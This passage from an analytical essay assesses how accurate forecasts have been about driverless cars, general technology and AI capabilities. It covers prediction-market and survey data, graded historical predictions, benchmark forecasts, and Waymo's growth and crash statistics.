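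The crowd's probability that Waymo would open a driverless service to the public fell from 75 to 15 percent and stayed there until 13 March 2018, when the organisers ruled that the event had happened. Kapoor and colleagues list this as one of only two questions that the crowd was still wrong about at the end. But the rules counted a service restricted to members of Waymo's Early Rider programme, and allowed an employee to ride in any seat but the driver's. Waymo didn't open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, 27 months after the deadline. A forecast of 15 percent scores 0.72 under the tournament's rules (lower is better), but would score 0.02 under the ordinary meaning of "open to the public".

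At least one independent forecaster also anticipated how the rollout would go. In 2018 Ted Sanders gave a 90 percent chance that self-driving cars would not be for sale by 2025, and the same chance that they would appear as taxis years before individuals could buy them. He expected companies to expand slowly, city by city, starting in the United States. All of these forecasts were right. However, Sanders brought them up himself five years later, and people whose forecasts have failed are less likely to do that.

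### How fast the service would spread

Once Waymo had a working service, some forecasters underestimated how quickly it would grow. In May 2025, when Waymo operated in four US metropolitan areas, Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One* (2025) asked how many it would operate in at the end of that year. The crowd's final forecast gave 83 percent to the correct answer, six or seven, but this was not difficult because the year was almost over.

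Good Judgment Open also asked about the end of 2027. When forecasting closed on 1 January 2026, the crowd gave 22 percent to nine areas or fewer and 42 percent to 13 or fewer. Waymo reached ten within eight weeks and 14 by September, sixteen months before the deadline. Unless Waymo pulls out of some cities, the answers to which the crowd gave 42 percent will prove too low. The site had told participants it would not score this question, so they may have taken less care over it.

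The spread of driverless cars can also be measured by their share of rides. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI asked them what percentage of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 2030 would use vehicles at Level 4 or above, which need no one ready to take over. The share was 0.27 percent in the last quarter of 2024. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the median forecasts of the experts and the general public for 2030. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the experts' median for 2027 and includes an interview with Dan Mayland, one of the panel's "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

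| Forecaster | Driverless share in 2027 | Driverless share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (median) | 7.3% | 20% |
| Dan Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% |
| General public (median) | not given | 12% |
| Goldman Sachs | not given | about 8% |

Mayland looked at how other technologies had spread, judged that robotaxis were near the start of the steep part of the curve, and doubled the share every year. Three doublings of 0.27 percent give 2.2 percent, and three more give 17.3 percent. To match the experts' figures, the share would have to triple every year until 2027, then grow by about 40 percent a year until 2030. Mayland suspects that the experts expected fast progress in AI to carry over to cars, and gave too little weight to the regulations and physical work involved in opening each new city.

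Waymo's recent growth is closer to the experts' path. It was providing more than 400,000 trips a week in February 2026 and said it was on track for over a million by the end of the year. That would mean roughly tripling at an annual rate, though it is sensible to discount company targets. Other forecasters expected far more than the panel did. *Will autonomous driving rideshares exceed human-driven rideshares by the start of 2030*, a play-money market on Manifold, stood at 55 percent. Independent forecasts for roughly the same date therefore range from a twelfth of US rides to more than half.

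### Bets on a car that can drive anywhere

In November 2010 the journalist Timothy Lee bet the economics writer Ryan Avent $500 about self-driving cars. Lee would win if, on the day Avent's infant daughter turned 16 in 2026, a person without a driving licence could not legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, fall asleep and wake up in Philadelphia (The Dish, *Learning To Drive, RIP*, 2010). Robotaxis still operate only in limited areas in and around single cities, so Lee has almost certainly won.

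His reasons have held up less well than his forecast. National Review quotes him as expecting juries to award huge damages against carmakers even if their cars were safer than human drivers. It also quotes him as expecting "the timidity of government regulators" to delay approval beyond 2026, but Arizona let Waymo carry the general public in driverless cars in 2020.

*The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (Atwood, 2022) describes a later bet with a similar standard. On 4 March 2022, the programmer John Carmack bet $10,000, payable to charity, that Level 5 cars would be commercially available for passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, took the other side because he thought everyone was underestimating the difficulty. Any of the ten most populous US cities counts, but Atwood specifies that the car must handle all conditions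 except natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo already operates in six of those ten cities, so Carmack would have won if the bet had been about Level 4.

Expectations for Level 5 have fallen even as robotaxis have spread. In June 2025 Manifold's *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* gave a 48 percent chance that ordinary consumers in the United States and Europe would be able to buy such a car by the end of 2029. By March 2026 the chance had fallen to 23 percent. The first year with a probability above one half moved from about 2030 to about 2031, so the expected wait did not shrink over those nine months. Few people were trading in this market, but industry insiders have also pushed back their forecasts. McKinsey's *Where to next?* found that they expected most uses of self-driving to arrive one to two years later than they had in 2023. The survey covered 91 decision-makers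 in January 2025, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*.

Some informed people still think Level 5 cars could come soon. Litman (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, thinks they may be on sale and legal in some places by the late 2020s. Hardly anyone thinks they will never come. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 94 percent chance that at least 95 percent of new US road vehicles will be Level 5 in 2075.

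### What this does to a base rate from company announcements

Not everyone was too optimistic about driverless cars. Optimism was common before 2020, even among people with nothing to sell, but plenty of people had doubts, and several of them bet money or published a probability. After Waymo's service began to spread, independent forecasters were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. The claim that everyone was too optimistic is closest to true for cars that can drive anywhere, whose expected arrival dates keep moving back.

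A failure rate taken from company announcements is therefore a reasonable starting point for judging another company announcement, but a poor one for judging a bet or a survey median. For example, late company claims took about twice as long as promised. Someone who doubled Christiano's median of two and a half years in July 2023 for that reason would have expected the tenth city in mid-2028, more than two years too late.

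Some of the difference comes from what people were forecasting, not how well they forecast it. An executive promises that one company will succeed, whereas Christiano's bets would have paid out if any company had. If ten companies each had an independent 15 percent chance of meeting a date, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 percent. The true figure would be lower, because the companies face the same obstacles, but it could still be high even if each company usually missed its dates.

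Independent forecasts also have a weakness, because there are few of them and they are not a random sample. We know about Christiano's bets because he wrote about losing them, and about Sanders's forecasts because he was pleased with them. These examples are enough to show that the companies' failure rate doesn't apply to everyone, but not to give a reliable failure rate for independent forecasters. They are also not entirely independent of the companies, as the New York question shows. A forecaster who averages a crowd's estimate with a company's date may be counting the company's optimism twice.

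## How technology and AI forecasts have scored

Researchers have graded far larger collections of general technology forecasts than exist for driverless cars. The hit rates range from 14 to 76 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in the grading rules.

### Large collections of old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that each expert rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers scored very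 well, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Albright found that about 80 percent of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but that no other field did much better than 50 percent.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to arrive, but only about 45 did. Giving every item a 90 percent chance would result in a Brier score of about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 for giving every item 50 percent.

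*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait for the event was within 30 percent of the forecast wait. A ten-year forecast therefore had to come true after seven to thirteen years, a slip factor between 0.7 and 1.3. The paper found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

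*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more, taken from 16 reports on technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time. Those based on expert opinion succeeded only 16 percent of the time, but nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report.

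Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a tested system, a product for sale or at least an experimental deployment. They could give partial credit, and forecasts about information technologies such as sensors and command systems averaged 0.87 out of 1, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

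Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had not become famous by predicting well. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions in the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most of these predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

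| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as a hit | Hit rate | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | The innovation had arrived by 2000, in the experts' view | 45% | Forecasts too early; the rule can detect no other error |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 | The event came within 30% of the forecast wait | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Too early as often as too late |
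| Mullins | 435 | The same | 35% overall, 37% for technology | Too early as often as too late |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | The technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% | Mostly too early, because of the rule |
| Karnofsky, on Arb's grading | 389 | Graders judged the prediction correct, leaving out ambiguous ones | Asimov 44%, Clarke 47%, Heinlein 32% | Not counted |

Forecasters of similar skill could score 76 percent under Kott and Perconti's rule and 14 percent under Fye and colleagues' rule, because the two rules treat timing differently. If someone in 2000 had forecast a new kind of guided shell for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count a success because the shell existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count a failure because the shell had to appear between 2014 and 2026.

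Only the date-based rule can detect forecasts that were too pessimistic, and both studies that used it found them as common as forecasts that were too optimistic. Technology forecasts in general therefore do not seem to lean as strongly toward optimism as those of driverless-car companies, which nearly always gave dates that were too early. However, an error in years can be calculated only for events that eventually happened, so the comparison leaves out the most optimistic forecasts, those of things that never happened.

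Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years, while Mullins found success rates of 33 to 36 percent whether forecasts were for ten years ahead or more than twenty. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's 16 reports partly for their analytical rigour, which may have excluded the wilder long-range forecasts.

### Vague claims, missing forecasts and generous graders

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a forecast from a 1964 report that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Another forecast in the report was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although armies had used the bazooka since 1942.

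Graders usually drop the forecasts they cannot check, which can greatly change the success rate. Mullins found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could verify only 435, of which 152, or 35 percent, succeeded. The rate would be 20 percent if all the unverified forecasts had failed and 63 percent if they had all succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but a predicted event often leaves more records if it happened than if it did not, so the true rate may well be below 35 percent. Arb's graders set aside 69 predictions as ambiguous or near misses. The three writers' combined rate is 44 percent without these, 37 percent if they all count as wrong and 52 percent if they all count as right.

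Even when graders mark a forecast clearly right or wrong, the verdict can be debatable. Arb's graders marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, though the first satellite went up in 1957. They apparently took him to mean mass travel. They marked him right for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net, but that only loosely describes today's air traffic control.

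Kott and Perconti's results show how much lenient grading can raise a score. Of the 81 forecasts they graded, 73 percent scored above one half and 81 percent scored one half or more. The figure rises to 89 percent if a forecast counts as correct for pointing to a field that has advanced and still attracts investment. That test is very easy to pass, since a technology can attract investment for decades without working. Kott and Perconti ran the US Army's research laboratory, which gave them some stake in finding that long-range forecasts are useful. But they also made the grading harsher by deleting the original forecasters' caveats, which turned "possible, if research succeeds" into a flat prediction.

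A hit rate also means little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read books. Some of Heinlein's hits were predictions that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. Arb rated each prediction for difficulty, and on the hard ones Asimov scored 48 percent, Clarke 58 percent and Heinlein 6 percent. None of the five studies compares its forecasts with what an ordinary informed person would have said at the time. The studies also omit important technologies that nobody forecast, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge.

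People tend to grade the forecasts they remember, which are those of forecasters who were right and experts who were spectacularly wrong. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 23 people whose dated AI forecasts failed between 1950 and 2026, all but one because they expected things too soon. The list includes only failures, so we cannot use it to estimate how often AI forecasts fail. It is also weak evidence that AI forecasts tend to be too early, because a forecast that misses its deadline is nearly always too early.

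### Early optimism about AI

AI's early leaders made some very optimistic forecasts. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and more than sixty years have now passed.

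*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined several such cases and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. But these cases are well known because prominent people made bold claims. When Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, most thought human-level AI was many decades away. His survey covers far more people than the few famous quotations from that period, and it suggests that the typical researcher was much more cautious than Simon.

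In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made between the 1950s and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for AI with human-like abilities. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when it was made. If each generation of forecasters picks a date about twenty years away, we can learn little about the state of the technology from those dates.

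Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from other people's. People still cite this result, but it rests on a mistake. The data did not record who was an expert. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, they seem to have misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and several people, including Rodney Brooks, ended up in both groups. Armstrong then compared the groups again:

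| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who worked on human-level AI expected it sooner than the other groups did. They may know more, or they may have chosen the work because they were optimistic. AI Impacts thinks the only plausible sources of substantial bias in predicted AI dates are this kind of selection and a tendency to publish optimistic predictions more often. Both make published dates earlier than those the field as a whole believes.

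### The moving medians of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of this selection because they ask everyone who published at certain conferences. Katja Grace and her collaborators have repeated the 2016 survey that included the question about truck drivers. Each time, they asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results and compares them with those from 2022.

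| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The median date hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. Forecasters should respond to news, so a change alone does not show poor judgement. But a change that large suggests either that the news was extraordinary or that the earlier median rested on little evidence.

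The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the automation of all occupations was 2116, almost 70 years later than the median for all tasks. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile. A prior based on a survey median should therefore allow for decades of uncertainty.

Nobody can score these dates yet, but some of the smaller forecasts in the 2016 survey can now be checked. Researchers were far too pessimistic about the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, giving a median of about 34 years for AI to match the best entrants. In November 2025, less than ten years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The same researchers were too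 optimistic about laundry. They gave a median of under six years for a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a shop worker, and no robot could do that by 2022.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The other two tests measure how well AI recognises actions in video and classifies images altered to fool it. Steinhardt (2022) reports the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*.

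| Test | Median forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the contest began. The forecasters expected it almost to double in under a year, but it rose sevenfold, to about the 50 percent they had expected in 2025. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress and thought that most of his colleagues had too. The forecasters expected too much progress only on the test with altered images, which measures reliability under attack instead of ordinary performance.

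Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, missed by more. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI and other fields. Asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, the superforecasters gave a median of 2035 and the specialists 2030. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and specialists at 8.6 percent. Those forecasts earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

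The participants expected more progress than has happened in green hydrogen and in machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, both physical technologies that need large plants, so they were not biased towards slow progress in everything. Paul Christiano's record is similarly mixed. He was too optimistic about robotaxis, but he gave AI only an 8 percent chance of winning an olympiad gold by 2025. He published that forecast in early 2022 as part of a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who put the chance at 16 percent or more.

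Scores have risen even faster since then. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and it was meant to last for years. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026).

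Forecasters may undershoot partly because such scores can rise suddenly after a slow start. A test is informative only while models fail most of it, so people forecast when the score is low and has barely moved. If many of the problems are about equally hard, a moderate gain in ability then solves most of them at once, producing a jump that a straight line through the early scores would not predict.

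### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters close to the AI companies have tended to err the other way. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That October he said the 90 percent figure was true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, but it was not true of software in general. Even at Google, coding agents wrote only about half of the code in February 2026, according to Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi. As with driverless cars, whether the forecast came true depends on whether one company's use is enough to count.

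*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes a very fast path to AI that surpasses people at everything. It includes numerical predictions that can be checked, such as a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best score then was about 75 percent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that ratio held throughout, each event would take about one and a half times as long as the scenario predicted. This error is much smaller than the superforecasters' error about the olympiad.

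The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has forecast rapid progress in computing since the 1980s, has a longer record of the same kind. According to Karnofsky, about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

OpenAI is an example of a company that met its date. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and warned that the company might fail completely. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the goal. The company defined the goal loosely and graded itself, but it has also published measurements. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Its next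 target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The slip factors for these forecasts cover a far wider range than those for driverless cars:

| Forecast | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: computer chess champion | 10 | 39 | 3.9 |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 20 | More than 60 | At least 3 |
| AI researchers, 2016: AI matches the best Putnam entrants | 34 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
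| Steinhardt's contest, 2021: 50% on MATH | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: olympiad gold | 13 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Specialists, 2022: olympiad gold | 8 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 0.5 at most | More than 0.9, judging by Google | At least 1.8 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025: measurable progress | – | – | About 1.5 |
| OpenAI, 2025: automated research intern | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0, by its own account |

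These forecasts are not a random sample, and the mathematics forecasts should not count as four separate errors because they all reflect one surprise. Still, no single correction would have improved every forecast. Doubling every predicted wait, as one might do based on the driverless-car record, would have improved Amodei's date but made the mathematics forecasts twice as bad.

### Capability and deployment

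A possible explanation is that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon others will use it. Older forecasts give some support for treating capability and adoption separately. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical expertise made little difference. The field mattered more, with Wise's hit rates running from 18 percent for housing to 78 percent for the most predictable area, according to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a textbook chapter.

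Arb's data also show that predictions about what technology could do were right more often than predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The three writers were right on 51 percent of the capability predictions and 35 percent of the rest, calculated by subtraction from Karnofsky's totals. Each writer did better on capability, and the gap was widest for Asimov, at 73 percent against 32 percent.

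These results show that deployment is harder to predict, but not that people expect it too soon. The evidence for expecting it too soon comes mainly from recent examples, such as Amodei's forecast and the dates companies gave for driverless cars, and those examples don't separate the kind of event from the kind of forecaster. Executives with something to sell made most of the deployment forecasts that proved too fast, while outsiders predicting test scores made most of the forecasts that proved too slow.

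The exceptions to this pairing differ in direction. *AI 2027* forecast faster progress in capabilities than occurred, as did Simon and Kurzweil. OpenAI set a company target for a capability, an AI research intern, and says it met the target on time. Independent forecasters have also underestimated commercial growth. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, the leading AI companies' revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, while scores on some coding and mathematics tests fell short of the median forecasts.

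How much a technology depends on physical equipment may matter more to forecast accuracy than whether the forecast is about capability or deployment. Laundry robots, hydrogen plants, weapons and robotaxis all took longer than forecasters expected or were harder to predict, while computing has been the most predictable field in several of these studies. A company can sell access to an AI model to millions of customers without building anything in their cities. An AI forecast that depends on factories, laboratories or vehicles therefore needs a larger allowance for delay than one about work done entirely on computers, even if both forecasts are about deployment.

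## What driverless services show in operation

In 2016, forecasters had almost no driverless operation to study. By 2026, Waymo alone had driven more than 300 million miles with nobody at the wheel (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*), and people outside the company could check much of its record.

| Year | Evidence available | Public driverless service |
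|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Google's cars drove 636,000 test miles in California, with 124 takeovers by the person at the wheel | None |
| 2020 | Waymo's cars drove 629,000 test miles in California, with 21 takeovers | Waymo in part of metropolitan Phoenix, from October |
| 2023 | Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of October | Waymo in Phoenix and San Francisco; Cruise in San Francisco until October |
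| 2026 | Waymo's driverless total passed 300 million miles | Waymo in 15 US cities, Tesla in parts of eight, Zoox in Las Vegas |

The takeover figures in the first two rows come from reports that California requires from companies testing with a person at the wheel. The reports call a takeover a *disengagement*, which means any occasion when that person takes over or the software hands back control. Google's project reported one for every 5,100 miles in 2016, and Waymo reported one for every 30,000 miles in 2020. These rates looked like steady progress, and the press often used them to rank companies.

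Disengagement rates were a poor guide to progress toward a driverless service. Cruise reported one disengagement per 28,500 miles in 2020, almost the same rate as Waymo, and later failed. Waymo's rate worsened to about one per 8,000 miles in 2021, while it was preparing its San Francisco service. Companies have some discretion over which takeovers count as disengagements, and they can improve their figures by choosing easier roads. California's reports also leave out driving in other states, including Arizona, where Waymo opened its first public driverless service.

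### San Francisco and the end of Cruise

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed both Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Cruise car's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

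Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and GM stopped funding the service in December 2024. Cruise also admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash.

Earlier in 2023 Cruise had announced that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. That could have been true, but a million miles is far too few to show how a car behaves after a rare kind of crash. The company's dealings with regulators probably did as much to end the service as the driving did, and no mileage figure could have predicted those dealings. Waymo, which had the same permission in San Francisco, kept operating and dropped its waiting list there in June 2024.

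### Waymo's growth

Waymo's total of driverless miles has grown quickly, though its percentage growth has slowed.

| Date | Driverless miles so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million | Waymo (2023) |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues |
| September 2025 | 127 million | CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) |
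| March 2026 | 220 million | Quartz (2026) |
| October 2026 | More than 300 million | Fraga |

Waymo's total mileage rose 18-fold in the 23 months to September 2025. The company added 93 million miles in the next six months, or about 47 million a quarter. In October 2026, El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put the rate at 50 million a quarter, only slightly faster.

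Growth in rides has slowed in a similar way. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It gave more than 400,000 a week in February 2026 and more than 500,000 in October, an increase of about a quarter in eight months. It will almost certainly miss its target of a million a week by the end of the year, since it would have to double its rides in about two months. If its weekly average for 2026 falls between the February and October figures, it will give 40 to 75 percent more rides than in 2025. That is well short of the yearly tripling in the driverless share of rides that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected.

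Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas where Waymo operated on 1 September 2026, but the accompanying table lists 14, which matches Waymo's own total. Either number is a poor measure of how much driving Waymo does in each city. By Herger's figures, Waymo had at least 3,800 cars, with more than 1,200 around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Those three areas had about two thirds of the fleet, while Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio had only dozens of cars each. Waymo is also still expanding its service areas, and in October it added nearly 250 square miles across five existing ones (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

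Herger's estimate of four million rides a month is too high. Herger scaled it up from 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, but state data show about 1.3 million a month for all of California in July and August. Waymo's figure of just over 500,000 rides a week works out to a little over two million a month nationwide.

Nobody outside the company knows whether Waymo's service can pay for itself. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division includes other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, so it can keep expanding for some time without making a profit.

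### What California's filings add

California publishes more detail than Waymo does. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the state's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, up 50 percent from September 2025.

Waymo's rides fell from an average of 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August. The third-quarter total was 4.08 million, 3 percent below the previous quarter's. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed only at the end of July, which may explain much of the dip. September's weekly rate was only 8 percent above the previous peak in April.

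Waymo's cars drove 18 percent more miles in California than in the previous quarter but gave fewer rides. No rider was aboard for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to serve new areas. In either case, a forecaster can measure adoption better by counting rides than miles.

In the filings, Waymo also reported 161,824 stops at which its remote staff helped a car, or about four per 100 rides and one per 206 miles. That is far less often than the one every few miles that Brooks has cited, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, because a count of stops could leave out advice given to a moving car. The rate per mile did not change between the second and third quarters, so Waymo's need for remote staff is growing in step with its driving, and there is no sign in these figures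 that the cars are becoming more independent.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Tesla began removing employees from some of its Austin taxis in January 2026. By November it was running taxis without them in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida, though its San Francisco service still had a driver in every car. Its taxis had covered 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October, about 1 percent of Waymo's total. In November Tesla overtook Waymo in driverless vehicles registered in Texas, and it had 1,958 by 4 December. But registration only permits a vehicle to operate, and many of these may not yet carry passengers.

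Zoox, which sells rides in Las Vegas in a vehicle without a steering wheel, is much smaller than Waymo, but Baidu's service in China is comparable in scale. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, when Waymo was averaging just under four million a quarter. Baidu's Chinese rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis. Baidu and Waymo developed their software separately and work under different regulators, so their combined rides are better evidence that the technology works than the same number from one company would be.

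### Crashes compared with human drivers

In 2023 Waymo reported two collisions of the kind people normally report to the police in its first million driverless miles. That count is too small to show whether its cars crash less often than human drivers. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.2 to 7.2 collisions per million miles, and the rate for human drivers in similar places is about four.

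By the end of October the data were much more informative. Kusano and colleagues, who work on safety at Waymo, compared 7.14 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. Three crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's rate precisely, but the upper end of its confidence interval is only about 1.2 per million miles.

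Later studies cover far more driving:

| Study | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, to October 2023 | 7.1 million | Any injury | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Those people normally report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Any injury | 0.7 | 3.8 | 82% |
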